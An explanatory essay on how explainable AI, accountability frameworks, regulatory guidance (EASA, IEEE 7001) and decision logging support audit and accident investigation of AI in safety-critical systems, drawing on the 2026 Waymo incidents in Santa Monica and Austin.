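# Explaining AI decisions for audit and accountability in safety-critical systems

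## Who asks for an explanation, and what they need it for

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do comparable harm, such as a car, an aircraft control system or a hospital ventilator. Many of these systems now contain artificial intelligence (AI), mostly software that learned its behaviour from data. When that software contributes to a decision, certifiers, accident investigators, courts and others need to find out how the decision came about so that they can check the system or hold someone to account for it. Their needs differ from those of the end user, the pilot, driver or clinician who relies on the system while it runs. The research field of explainable AI (XAI) offers them some tools, but they also depend on older ones, such as logs, certification files and accident investigation procedures.

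### One crash and the questions it raised

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was heading north at 17 mph past an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane and hurried between that car and the SUV ahead, crossing the road in front of the Waymo car. Video shows that the Waymo car braked but still hit her, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She fell, walked to the curb and reported minor injuries.

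Waymo soon published an explanation, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). The company said that its system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also claimed that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) included this claim along with news of the federal investigation.

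All this helps explain why the impact was slow, but not why the car was doing 17 mph beside a line of stopped cars at school drop-off time, which the comparison takes as given. The federal vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), instead opened an investigation into whether the car had exercised appropriate caution so near a school. It also planned to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, whether they keep to posted limits, and what the company did after the impact. The limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15-mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, a distance that a car at 17 mph covers in 1.6 seconds.

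Other people would ask different questions about the same few seconds. A passenger, had there been one, would have wanted to know why the car braked so hard and whether it was safe to stay inside. A safety engineer needs to know whether detection was late, whether the software failed to allow for a child stepping out of the queue, or whether the brakes were slow. A certifier has to look beyond this crash to every school street where the same software is in use, across a fleet that NHTSA put at about 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB's investigators want the probable cause and a recommendation that would prevent the next collision. An insurer wants to know whether the operator met the safety requirements, since that affects who pays, and a court would ask who is liable.

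Some people who ask for an explanation have to establish the facts before they can look for reasons. NHTSA's opening notice placed the child behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB, working from video, describes the SUV as waiting in line at a stop sign.

Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) make a similar point in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, using an invented crash in which a self-driving car runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the software interpreted its inputs. The passenger wants to hear that the car was avoiding a person, and the court wants to know the rules behind the decision and who is responsible for the damage. They argue that an explanation made for one of these roles is useless for the others. This is slightly overstated, since an engineer looking for a fault and an investigator looking for a cause can work from much the same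 timeline.

### Stakeholders, purposes and timing

*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) sorts the people who ask for explanations into eight classes and their reasons into six purposes. Clarity is the basic understanding that every other purpose depends on. Compliance means showing that a system meets law, regulation or good practice. Confidence means deciding how far to rely on an output, while consent and control covers knowingly accepting a recommendation or taking back control in time. Challenge means contesting an output, and continual improvement means using what went wrong to improve the system. The table shows which purposes apply to each class and when each class needs its explanation.

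| Who asks | Relation to the system | Purpose | When, relative to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Approve the system and oversee its use | Confidence, compliance | Before (at approval) |
| Service providers | Put the system forward, vouch for it, may be liable | Confidence, compliance, continual improvement | Before deployment; also after an incident |
| End users, such as car drivers | Use the system and feel its effects directly | Challenge, consent and control | During |
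| Expert users, such as clinicians and remote pilots | Use the system on others' behalf and may answer for the result | Confidence, consent and control, challenge | During |
| Prediction-recipients, such as patients | Feel the effects without using the system | Challenge | During; after, in legal proceedings |
| Accident investigators | Analyse the event and recommend changes | Clarity, compliance, continual improvement | After |
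| Lawyers and courts | Determine liability | Challenge, on behalf of those affected | After |
| Insurers | Cover the financial risk, may demand proof of compliance | None assigned | None assigned |

McDermid and colleagues based the scheme on their experience with developers, industry and regulators, and they call for empirical work to test it. It covers the people who assign blame and cost least well. Where they match explanation methods to stakeholders, courts appear only in a footnote and insurers are not listed. The girl in Santa Monica also fits poorly. She is closest to a prediction-recipient, but typical prediction-recipients are patients and mortgage applicants, who at least know that somebody is making a decision about them.

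How much detail an explanation can contain depends on how soon someone must act on it. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) describes a partly automated car that fails to slow for a cyclist. The driver needs to know immediately that the car has not recognised the cyclist, so that she can step in. Whoever diagnoses the failure later needs a detailed record of every part of the car's decision-making, which would have overwhelmed the driver.

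### What the terms mean

An explanation, in the broadest sense, is an account that makes a decision comprehensible to a particular person. Beaudouin and colleagues treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms, but Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, distinguish between them, which is useful for audit. They call a system interpretable if it is simple enough for a reasonably experienced user to understand both the output and the causal process behind it. They call a system explainable if it supplies an explanation as an additional output. That explanation may misrepresent the process and still satisfy people. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 finding that people accept empty information as long as it has the grammatical form of an explanation.

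Transparency means that information about a system's design, data and workings is available. Traceability means that someone can follow a decision back through the steps that led to it, and then to the data, requirements and people behind those steps. An audit is a systematic check against stated criteria by someone independent of the builders. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of a system, and of the processes that produced it, to undergo such a check.

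A system can have one of these properties and lack another. A company could make its neural network transparent by publishing every number inside it, but that would still not explain why the car braked when it did. A braking rule that fits on one page is interpretable, yet if the operator keeps no log of the inputs, no one can establish which branch of the rule applied in a given case. With a complete log, an investigator can retrieve the camera image, the software version, the output and the name of the engineer who approved the release, and still not learn why that image produced that output.

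Kuznietsov and colleagues would not call this last system traceable, because they require that an outside auditor can follow the whole causal chain from input to output. Any system that relies on an opaque model fails that test, so few modern automated cars would pass. The looser sense of "traceable" is therefore more practical for an investigator, as long as nobody assumes that a complete log fully explains a decision.

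Verma and colleagues state outright that a system can also be auditable without being explainable. An auditor could run a pedestrian detector on a thousand recorded street crossings and compare its misses with a permitted maximum, without knowing how the detector works. Kuznietsov and colleagues add the term justifiability for cases where someone can show that an output was good without showing how the system computed it. Waymo's comparison with an attentive human driver is one such justification.

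### Accountability needs someone to answer to

Accountability, unlike the other terms, describes a relationship between people or organisations rather than a system or the information about it. The standard definition comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens set out to give a loose political word a testable meaning. His definition requires an actor who is obliged to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

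Some scholars dispute the last condition because they think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens keeps it because the possibility of consequences, whether or not they follow, separates being held to account from merely providing information. He avoids the word "sanctions" to include bodies such as ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but whose findings lead others to act. He also denies that transparency amounts to accountability, because information can be published without any particular forum scrutinizing it.

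Waymo gave its account of the Santa Monica crash in both ways. Its public statement was open to everyone, but no reader could make the company answer a follow-up question. Its report to NHTSA on January 28 was compulsory, and the regulator can investigate further and press for a recall. The NTSB is closer to the ombudsman, since it issues recommendations and leaves others to carry them out. An audit can also happen without any forum. Verma and colleagues note that organisations rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders, so a company may examine its system thoroughly without being accountable to anyone.

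The actor in this scheme has to be a person or an organisation, because a car has no conduct to justify and cannot pay a fine. McDermid and colleagues reach the same conclusion on technical grounds. XAI methods can show which features of the data carried weight in a model's output, but they cannot provide a good reason for that weight, which came from the feature's success during training. The people who chose the data and ran the training therefore have to provide the justification.

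### What a learned model is

In conventional safety software an engineer writes the rule. A line of code might order full braking whenever an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance, and a reviewer can follow that line back to a written requirement. With a learned model, developers choose a general mathematical form that contains a very large number of adjustable values, the parameters. A training program then adjusts those values until the outputs match a set of examples well enough. In symbols the model is a function

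y = f(x; θ)

where x is the input (a camera image, say), θ stands for the parameters, and y is the output, perhaps a 90% probability that the image contains a pedestrian.

The code for f is mostly multiplication and addition, and no line of it mentions children or SUVs. Its behaviour towards them depends on θ, which may hold millions of numbers that no engineer chose one by one. A reviewer can therefore learn from the code how the computer calculates, but not why it classes one shape as a pedestrian and another as a life-size picture on the side of a bus. The patterns in the model also need not correspond to anything a person would look for. McDermid and colleagues point out that noise too faint for a human to notice can change how some systems classify an image. Small models, such as short decision trees, are an exception because people can read them directly.

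Some of the reasons exist outside the code, in decisions people make about safety. For example, the developers of a pedestrian detector may accept more false alarms in return for fewer missed pedestrians, and someone can be asked to defend that decision.

A local explanation covers why a particular input x led to a particular output y, while a global explanation covers how f behaves across the whole range of inputs. A regulator deciding on approval mainly needs a global explanation, since no crash has happened yet. An investigator starts with a local explanation, then also needs a global one to judge whether the same thing will happen again.

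McDermid and colleagues use a hospital example to show what a global explanation can add. They compared two neural networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 86.5% and 87.1%. They then applied a feature attribution method, which scores each input for its part in the output. Age, gender and ethnicity all scored near zero in one network, but age and gender mattered more in the other, a difference that could not be seen from the accuracy figures. They warn against concluding that the first network is less biased, because ignoring a personal characteristic rarely removes bias and can make it worse. The explanation does, however, help a regulator ask the developer a better question.

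### The model and the system around it

A full account of f would leave much of a driving system unexplained. Kuznietsov and colleagues divide such a system into perception, planning and prediction, and control. Learned models may perform some of these tasks. A single network may instead replace most of the separate parts, which makes the source of an error harder to find. Sensors, hand-written rules, alarms and people surround the software. The decision chain is the sequence from sensor or data input, through model outputs, rules and human actions, to the effect in the world.

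A human decision in that chain was central to an incident in Austin, Texas, eleven days before the Santa Monica crash. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an unoccupied Waymo car that stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended.

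An explanation of the perception model would show, at most, why the software sent the prompt. To learn why the agent said no, an investigator would need to know what the agent could see, how long the agent had to answer, and how the agent had been trained. The investigator would also need to know why Waymo let a one-word reply release a car that had already stopped as the law requires. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

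The month before, Waymo had told NHTSA that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software after earlier incidents with school buses. NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If wrong answers from remote agents contributed to other violations, correcting the driving model alone would not have prevented them.

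## Explanations for auditors and explanations for users: the arguments

The remote agent who answered "No" about the school bus needed to know at once what the car was doing, whereas the investigators now studying that answer can take months to find out. The case for putting investigators, certifiers and courts first when deciding what a safety-critical system must be able to explain rests partly on how little users can do with an explanation and partly on where the reasons for a decision lie.

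### Users with no time to read, and systems with no user

McDermid and colleagues doubt that drivers could make much use of explanations given in the moment. A car at 17 mph travels about 75 feet in the three seconds it takes to read a twelve-word message at four words a second. They therefore suggest that developers of automated vehicles might be justified in using more powerful but less readable models, as long as investigators can still analyse them after an incident. The feature attributions for their ventilator networks took one to two minutes to compute on a modest computer, which is far too slow for a driver but fast enough for an investigator.

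Some systems operate with no user present, as the empty Waymo car in Austin did. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, sorts AI applications in aviation into three levels by how much authority the system has. At Level 1, a person makes the decisions and carries them out with the system's help. At Level 2, the system can choose and perform actions, but the end user oversees it and can override it at any time. Level 3 gives the system full authority, and in its upper half, Level 3B, no end user takes part. At Level 3B there is no end user to read an explanation, but a certifier and an accident investigator would still need one.

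### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can also do harm by persuading its reader to accept a wrong answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked more than a thousand crowdworkers to judge the sentiment of reviews or answer logic questions from law-school admission tests. They used an AI about as accurate as the people, so that each could catch some of the other's errors. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as the words in a review that had most influenced the answer. Working with the AI improved participants' accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

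Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran a series of experiments with 3,800 participants for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and its workings were either visible or hidden, but its predictions were the same in every version. Participants who saw the workings of the two-input version were better at predicting the model's estimates, but no better at following them when that would have helped. Seeing the workings also made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

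The users saw the model's real workings, a simple weighted sum, so a misleading explanation cannot account for that result. Investigators need explanations to be faithful, meaning that they match what produced the output, but faithfulness did not make these users better at catching errors.

Both experiments used members of the public who faced no danger, so they are weak evidence about pilots or surgeons. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) brings together later experiments on how people use AI advice, including some with professionals. In one (Dell'Acqua, 2022), 181 recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with an AI's help. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system spent less time, made fewer clicks and did worse overall than those with a 75% accurate one. Experienced recruiters were more inclined to disregard the AI's advice, so experience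 improved results with the less accurate system and worsened them with the more accurate one.

People can also trust a system too little. Buijsman describes a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They decided alone, then saw an AI's answer, which was right 86% of the time, and could change their minds. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. They scored 53.9% with its help, compared with 55.5% for people without it.

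These later results complicate the lesson of the 2021 findings. A participant who accepted every answer about the hotel reviews would have scored about 86%, so an explanation that only made people more compliant would have raised their scores. In a cockpit or an intensive-care unit, however, the person is often there to catch rare but serious errors, and greater compliance weakens that check even if it improves average accuracy. The figures Buijsman quotes compare levels of accuracy and advice but do not isolate the effect of an explanation, so they neither overturn nor replicate the 2021 findings.

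### What an explanation of the output leaves out

An explanation for a user normally covers the output that user sees, but the problem can start elsewhere in the decision chain, as with the remote agent's reply in Austin. The recruiters' results are another reason for an auditor to look at the whole chain, since a better model led to worse decisions once people had adjusted to it.

An explanation of the output also leaves out the justification, which developers must give for both their data and their model. If they claim that an automated car can handle a country's road junctions, they have to show that the training data cover every kind of junction found there and explain why they chose that dataset, neither of which can be done by analysing a single braking decision.

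Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from companies such as Airbus, Thales and Renault, set out where those human choices enter. They separate three sources of error, which can be written as differences between functions:

f − h = (f − h₁) + (h₁ − h₂) + (h₂ − h)

Here f is the ideal function and h is the model that training produced. The model h₁ is the closest match to f that the chosen type of model could achieve, and h₂ is the best that this type could achieve with the available training data. The gap f − h₁ therefore comes from the choice of model type, h₁ − h₂ from the choice of data, and h₂ − h from a training procedure that did not reach h₂.

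Suppose a pedestrian detector misses a child. A feature attribution might show that the detector gave weight to the parked cars and little to the child's outline. An investigator could not tell from this whether the model was too simple, the data contained too few children, or the training ended badly. Each possibility traces back to a different decision, often made by a different person.

### The operator who has to step in

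None of this helps a pilot who must decide now whether to override the system. EASA expects end users to become less aware of the logic behind automatic actions as systems gain authority. This could make them work less effectively with the system, and either damage their trust in it or keep that trust from forming. At Level 2, the end user also remains accountable for the operation. It would be unfair to hold a pilot accountable for not overriding a system if the cockpit didn't show what the system was doing or its confidence level.

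Clinicians have a similar claim, and usually more time than a driver. McDermid and colleagues describe a doctor who has examined the patient and has information the model lacks, such as a biopsy result. If this information points to a different conclusion from the model's, it may help the doctor to see how the patient would have had to differ for the model to produce the same conclusion as the doctor.

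This objection shows that explaining decisions only to auditors is not enough. But an explanation for operators cannot replace one for auditors, because operators need only the information that helps them decide what to do next. A pilot deciding whether to take control may need to know that the system is outside its operating conditions (the situations its developers designed it for), but does not need the history of the training data at that moment.

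The message to the operator is also part of the decision chain, so an investigator should examine it like any other part. A message that arrived two seconds late, or that the pilot misread, may explain the accident better than anything inside the model. Designers should also test such messages on the people who will use them, in conditions where the system is sometimes wrong, because the apartment experiment gives little reason to assume that more information will help.

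### Reasons owed to the people affected

Another objection concerns people who neither operate nor audit the system. Buijsman gathers several arguments that they are owed reasons for its decisions, regardless of the effect on safety. They need these reasons in order to speak up for themselves, regard a decision as legitimate, run their own lives and, as patients, share in decisions about their treatment. An auditor's certificate does not meet these needs. Whether the law grants a right to reasons is a separate question.

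In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman argues that explainability has mainly served developers and companies while neglecting users and affected communities. She cites a 2020 study of 20 organisations, most of which used explanations internally, largely so that engineers could check their own models. If that is typical, giving users less priority would further reduce the little they already have.

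But Newman's examples also show the limits of explaining things to the public. When students in England learned that a simple algorithm had assigned their exam results based partly on their schools' past performance, they understood it well enough to protest. She observes that users should not have to judge whether a process is good enough, or force changes when it is not. Someone with access and authority has to do that for them, and she calls for independent auditing and updated liability rules.

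How far an audit can substitute for an explanation depends on whether the affected person had a choice to make. A patient deciding whether to accept a treatment needs reasons beforehand, in words she understands, and no later investigation can replace them. The girl in Santa Monica had no such choice. Her family needs a trustworthy account of the crash, and the audit has to come first because that account must draw on evidence that only an investigator can obtain and check.

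### Are good test results enough?

Some philosophers deny that explanations are necessary for either audience. Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should put accuracy first. As Buijsman summarizes the argument, doctors have often used treatments that work without knowing why, so it would be odd to hold AI to a stricter standard. Insisting on an explainable model may also mean accepting a less accurate one, which would harm patients through missed diagnoses and needless tests.

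London limits this claim to fields where people do not understand the underlying causes. Parts of medicine fit that description, but cars and aircraft fit it less well. Engineers know what determines a stopping distance, and a regulator can reasonably expect them to explain a braking rule. London's claim applies better to recognising a pedestrian in an image, since nobody can write down a complete rule for that. The conflict he assumes between accuracy and explainability is also uncertain. Buijsman cites several empirical studies that found no clear inverse relation between the two.

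Buijsman mainly replies that a model's accuracy can differ from that of the final decision. The hotel-review participants gained nothing from an AI that was far better than they were. His argument refutes the claim that accuracy alone is enough. It supports explanations for users less strongly, because explanations did not further improve the crowdworkers' accuracy in the 2021 experiments. Buijsman concedes that current explanations typically fall short of what his argument requires. He proposes instead to confine opaque AI to supporting roles, so that a person can explain the final decision without referring to the AI. A doctor or recruiter could work this way, but an emergency braking system cannot, because no person makes the decision. Accountability then depends on what others can establish before and after the event.

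Philosophers who put reliability first also require more than good test results. Durán and Jongsma, whose 2021 paper Buijsman discusses, hold that doctors may rely on an opaque system if it is a reliable process. Durán later defined reliability as depending on how people specified, coded, used and maintained the system, as well as on its test results. An outsider could not confirm any of that without records, so most of the need for an audit remains even if nobody has to explain the model.

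An objection from within auditing is that an auditor may need no explanation of the model at all. Suppose the pedestrian detector in the earlier example misses nobody in a thousand recorded street crossings. If its true chance of a miss is p per crossing, the chance of a thousand successes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.003, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the detector misses no more than about 3 pedestrians in 1,000. In general, the limit is roughly 3/n after n tests without a failure. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million crossings without a miss, all independent and typical of the streets where the car will drive.

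Such a test may be all an auditor needs when the harm is frequent and moderate. It becomes impractical when the permitted failure rate is very low, and it reveals little about situations that nobody thought to include. Buijsman recalls that Tesla's software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the highway. A test set of any size would have missed this fault if it didn't include a low moon. McDermid and colleagues doubt that checks on machine learning will ever be as rigorous as those on conventional safety software, so they expect explanations to play a larger part in approval. Verma and colleagues define auditability so that it does not depend on explainability, but they still count the opacity of complex models among the main technical barriers to auditing them.

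An explanation can suggest where to look for failures, for example by showing that a detector depends heavily on the colour of a light and hardly at all on its surroundings. It does not reduce the number of tests that the formula requires. After an accident, an auditor who knows only the overall failure rate cannot tell whether the same conditions would cause the same failure again.

### How EASA and the IEEE separate the audiences

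Regulators and standards bodies already make this distinction in their documents. EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, on how an AI application produces its results. It divides explainability into two types according to who needs the information, as the table shows.

| | Operational explainability | Development and post-operations explainability |
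|---|---|---|
| Audience | End users, such as flight crew, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers | Developers, certification authorities, safety investigators |
| What they need it for | To build trust, anticipate the system's behaviour and understand its actions | To link inputs causally to outputs, find errors, bias and the model's limits, and support certification and investigation |
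| Level of detail | Whatever suits the operation | A very detailed view of the system's inner function |
| Where it applies | Design principles start at Level 1B, where the system helps people choose decisions and actions | All levels, from 1 to 3 |

EASA proposes five attributes of operational explainability that a certifier could assess: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. Timeliness and level of abstraction matter most to someone who has to act. Validity matters to both users and auditors, because a prompt, clear message can still be wrong and the pilot cannot check it.

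Under EASA's requirements, the applicant (the company seeking approval) should list everyone other than end users who will need an explanation at any stage of the system's life, with their roles and expected expertise. It should then describe what each group needs and document the methods that will supply it. These needs include at least a stronger link between input and output, the detection of remaining bias and the absence of unintended behaviour. EASA adds that explanation is impractical without prior confidence in how the developers trained and tested the model. EASA also wants the system to record the data that investigators will need.

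EASA puts certifiers and investigators in one category, which hides the fact that certifiers mainly need global explanations while investigators start from local ones. Elsewhere it does distinguish the two kinds of explanation, and it notes that local ones can also be simple enough for end users.

This concept paper is early, non-binding guidance. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. The consultation opened on November 10, 2025, according to *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), a notice from the Czech civil aviation authority. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that a second proposal will connect the framework to existing aviation rules (*Navigating the Runway*). EASA kept the broad idea in a 2026 paper on the International Civil Aviation Organization's website, which describes explainability as information for users, organisations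 and authorities, at a level that fits the safety and operational context.

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, divides the audience into five groups: users, the general public, certifiers and auditors, incident investigators, and expert advisers in legal or administrative proceedings. Each group has its own scale, from 0 (no transparency) to 5. On the users' scale, a system at level 3 can explain its most recent action to the user on request, and at level 4 it can also describe what it would do in a given situation. The investigators' scale covers what the system records, and the certifiers' scale covers evidence of how its developers designed and checked it.

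Because the scores are separate, a care robot could answer its user's questions fluently and still score zero for investigators if it stored nothing. A buyer can see that gap before signing a contract. A single transparency score would hide it, and more persuasive answers from the robot would make people less likely to look for it.

### What people in industry said

Practitioners' views were less settled than these documents suggest. For *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, Decker, Gross and colleagues (2023) interviewed 36 people for 45 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees worked at Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes, mostly in industrial automation and autonomous vehicles. They included data scientists, managers, safety engineers and two certification engineers.

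Respondents disagreed about certification along the same lines as the argument over testing. Some favoured black-box tests on datasets that only the certification authority would hold, and said that certifiers do not need to understand the model. Others expected authorities to demand that developers understand their models in depth. Those who wanted explanation methods used in certification disagreed about whether the authority or the developer should apply them.

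The safety specialists were concerned that safety arguments usually depend on causes, whereas a learned model captures correlations. Interviewees thought explanation methods could help find errors and support safety audits, but could not establish a safety claim alone. Many safety engineers had apparently never heard of these methods. Data scientists said the methods helped them see whether a model had learned something sensible, but often did not show whether it was ready for deployment.

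Decker and colleagues also set out to test whether explanation methods support audits, but found little evidence because interviewees did not know whether regular audits of industrial AI would ever exist. That uncertainty dates from before the EU adopted the AI Act. All six researchers worked at Siemens, and almost everyone they interviewed built, sold or studied AI, so the study is better evidence of what suppliers expected of auditors than of what auditors need.

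In the interviews, data scientists tended to dislike taking responsibility for their models because they found them hard to test, and several interviewees hoped that explanation methods would relieve some of that burden. The relief is deserved if an explanation helps a developer find and fix a weakness, but an explanation that merely gives everyone something to sign makes it harder to identify who should be held accountable for the release.

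### Where the aims conflict, and where one record can serve both

The aims of explanations for users and for auditors conflict most clearly over trust. EASA lists building the end user's trust among the purposes of operational explanations, and a designer with that goal will be tempted to make them tidy and confident, leaving out doubts and near misses. An auditor is looking for reasons to withhold trust, including these. Anyone using the text on a user's screen as evidence of how the system reached its decision should therefore check it against other records first.

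Another conflict is over how much to disclose. Newman warns that explanations can reveal details of a model's training data or help a competitor copy the model. A company can show these explanations to a regulator under a duty of confidence, but it cannot bind every passenger to one. The audiences may also need different models. A driver who has no time to read a model gains little from a readable one, whereas a clinician at a bedside might reasonably give up some accuracy for it.

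The need for brevity is less of a problem, because the short account and the long one can come from the same record. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) shows how this might work for a wheeled robot that inspects drums of radioactive waste. Every sensor reading and decision passes through one central component. One program in this component chooses between plans using explicit logical rules, and another stores the information and answers questions about it.

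Suppose the robot was heading for point B but went to point C instead. Its operator asks why and is told that the sensors indicated an obstacle on the way to B and the rules forbid collisions. A nuclear inspector, who wants to know whether the robot would ever break a safety rule, asks why it cannot go to point X. The component tests that instruction without moving the robot, finds that X is too close to a drum, and reports the rule that blocked the plan. In an emergency, the operator would get a shorter answer from the same stored information.

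Luckcuck and colleagues proposed this design but had not built it. It also depends on keeping the main decisions in readable rules and limiting learned models to narrower tasks, such as recognising objects in images. A car controlled by one large network has no list of plans and rules to consult, but part of the approach still applies to such systems. EASA wants systems to monitor whether their inputs stay within the specified operating conditions and how confident their outputs are. Pilots can use these readings as warnings during the flight, and investigators can use the same readings afterwards to find out when the trouble began.

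The robot's answer about the obstacle is only as accurate as its vision software. If the software mistook a shadow for an obstacle, the answer correctly reports the robot's belief, but the belief is wrong. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest showing the operator the image along with the answer, and their design stores the raw sensor data with the belief the robot formed from it. The operator can then see from the image that the path is clear. An investigator could use the same image months later to find out how often the software makes this mistake.

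## What has to be recorded while the system runs

A decision log is the automatic, time-stamped record of a system's inputs, outputs and internal states, and of what people did while it ran. Its designers have to decide in advance what an investigator will want to know, because an input that the system discards can't be recovered after an accident. The operator of the inspection robot, for example, can check the robot's belief about an obstacle against the camera image only because the robot is designed to store both.

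Developers will make some wrong choices about what to log. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging, states that they cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and that the answer can change later. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on the same subject, has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. Logging also costs money and can slow the system down.

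### What starts a recording

EASA proposes the simplest rule, which is to start recording automatically before or when the AI system begins to operate and continue until it stops. This captures failures that nobody foresaw, but it produces the most data.

The alternative is to write an entry only when an event triggers one. The ISO/IEC draft groups these triggers by source. Triggers from ordinary operation include software errors, unusual inputs, and users' requests with their outcomes. Automated monitoring can trigger an entry by issuing a warning, for example that an input lies outside the range the system was built for. People who oversee the system can also trigger an entry.

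A recording trigger works only if the system detects the event. A pedestrian detector that misses a child produces no detection, so a log of detections would contain nothing about her. CEN's draft allows for this by defining an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. An engineer could apply this definition by having the system compare two sensors and save the data from both when the laser scanner detects an object in the road but the camera software does not.

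The school bus incident in Austin would be harder to catch. It could have happened without a sensor failing or a reading crossing a limit, so a log that recorded only faults might have missed it entirely.

### What an entry has to contain

An investigator of that incident would want the camera images from the moment the car stopped, the perception software's interpretation of them, and its confidence level. The log would also have to include the prompt, the picture the remote agent saw, the reply, and the time of each. It would also have to include the commands the software sent to the brakes and motor and what the car then did, because the car may not carry out a command exactly.

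The log has to record the software version as well as the input. If a model computes y = f(x; θ), an engineer who has both the input x and the parameters θ can run it again and check that it gives y. Operators often update the software in their fleets, so an engineer who has only x may test the old input on a new model. Many systems also carry information over from one moment to the next, such as the estimated path of a cyclist, and the log has to include that too.

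Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, proposes a fuller record for a warehouse robot. Each entry holds the time, the detected objects with the sensor readings behind them, the robot's estimate of its situation, the chosen action, the alternatives, and the reason for the choice. In one simulated encounter, the robot stopped for a worker 1.5 metres away. The log recorded a collision risk of 0.70 and that the robot would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least two metres away. An investigator could use this entry to learn why the robot stopped, but not why its vision software classified the object as a worker.

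Temel tested the design in 500 simulated decision cycles and reports that 98.1% of the decisions could be reconstructed. But the paper also counts 23 incomplete records, which would make the figure 95.4%. The simulation cut off 2% of the recorded reasons and let 2.5% of the calculations of alternatives time out, so about 95.6% of records would be complete on average. Because the 95.4% largely follows from these settings, the test is weak evidence of how the log would perform in a real warehouse.

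In the results for each scenario, the record had gaps only when a forklift was approaching on a collision course. Temel attributes the gaps to delays in writing data under heavy load. A real recorder could have the same weakness, since an emergency often gives the computer more to process.

### One clock for every entry

If the clocks in the car in Austin and the remote agent's computer in Michigan differ by two seconds, the answer can appear to come before the question. Engineers can reduce the error by regularly setting every device to a common reference, such as satellite time. They can also log the last measured difference so that an investigator can correct for it.

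An entry needs both the time a sensor captured the data and the time the recorder stored it. A car going 17 mph travels 2.5 feet if the delay between the two is a tenth of a second. To check Waymo's claim about how early its car detected the girl in Santa Monica, an investigator would compare the capture time of the first image that shows her with the time the car first detected her.

### How much a car can keep

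Storing everything would spare designers the choice of what to record, but the quantities make it impractical. Consider an imaginary car with eight cameras, each taking 30 images a second of two million pixels, at 1.5 bytes per pixel:

8 × 2,000,000 × 1.5 × 30 = 720,000,000 bytes per second

That is 720 megabytes (MB) a second, not counting data from radar or laser scanners. The table assumes that the car drives 20 hours a day and that its operator keeps the data for 180 days. A terabyte (TB) is a thousand gigabytes (GB), roughly the capacity of a laptop's drive.

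| What the operator keeps | Rate or size | Per car per day | Per car over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raw camera images | 720 MB a second | 51.8 TB | 9,331 TB |
| The same images as video compressed 50 times | 14.4 MB a second | 1.04 TB | 187 TB |
| Raw images for 40 seconds around each of ten events a day | 28.8 GB per event | 288 GB | 51.8 TB |
| Decision log only, 5 kilobytes ten times a second | 0.05 MB a second | 3.6 GB | 648 GB |

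For a fleet of 3,067 cars, the size of Waymo's in the recall, the raw images would take up about 28.6 million terabytes.

Compressing recorded video saves storage but can damage the evidence. Compression discards detail that people hardly notice but that can affect how a model classifies an image. If an engineer reruns the model on the compressed video, the model may detect a pedestrian it missed during the drive, or miss one it detected.

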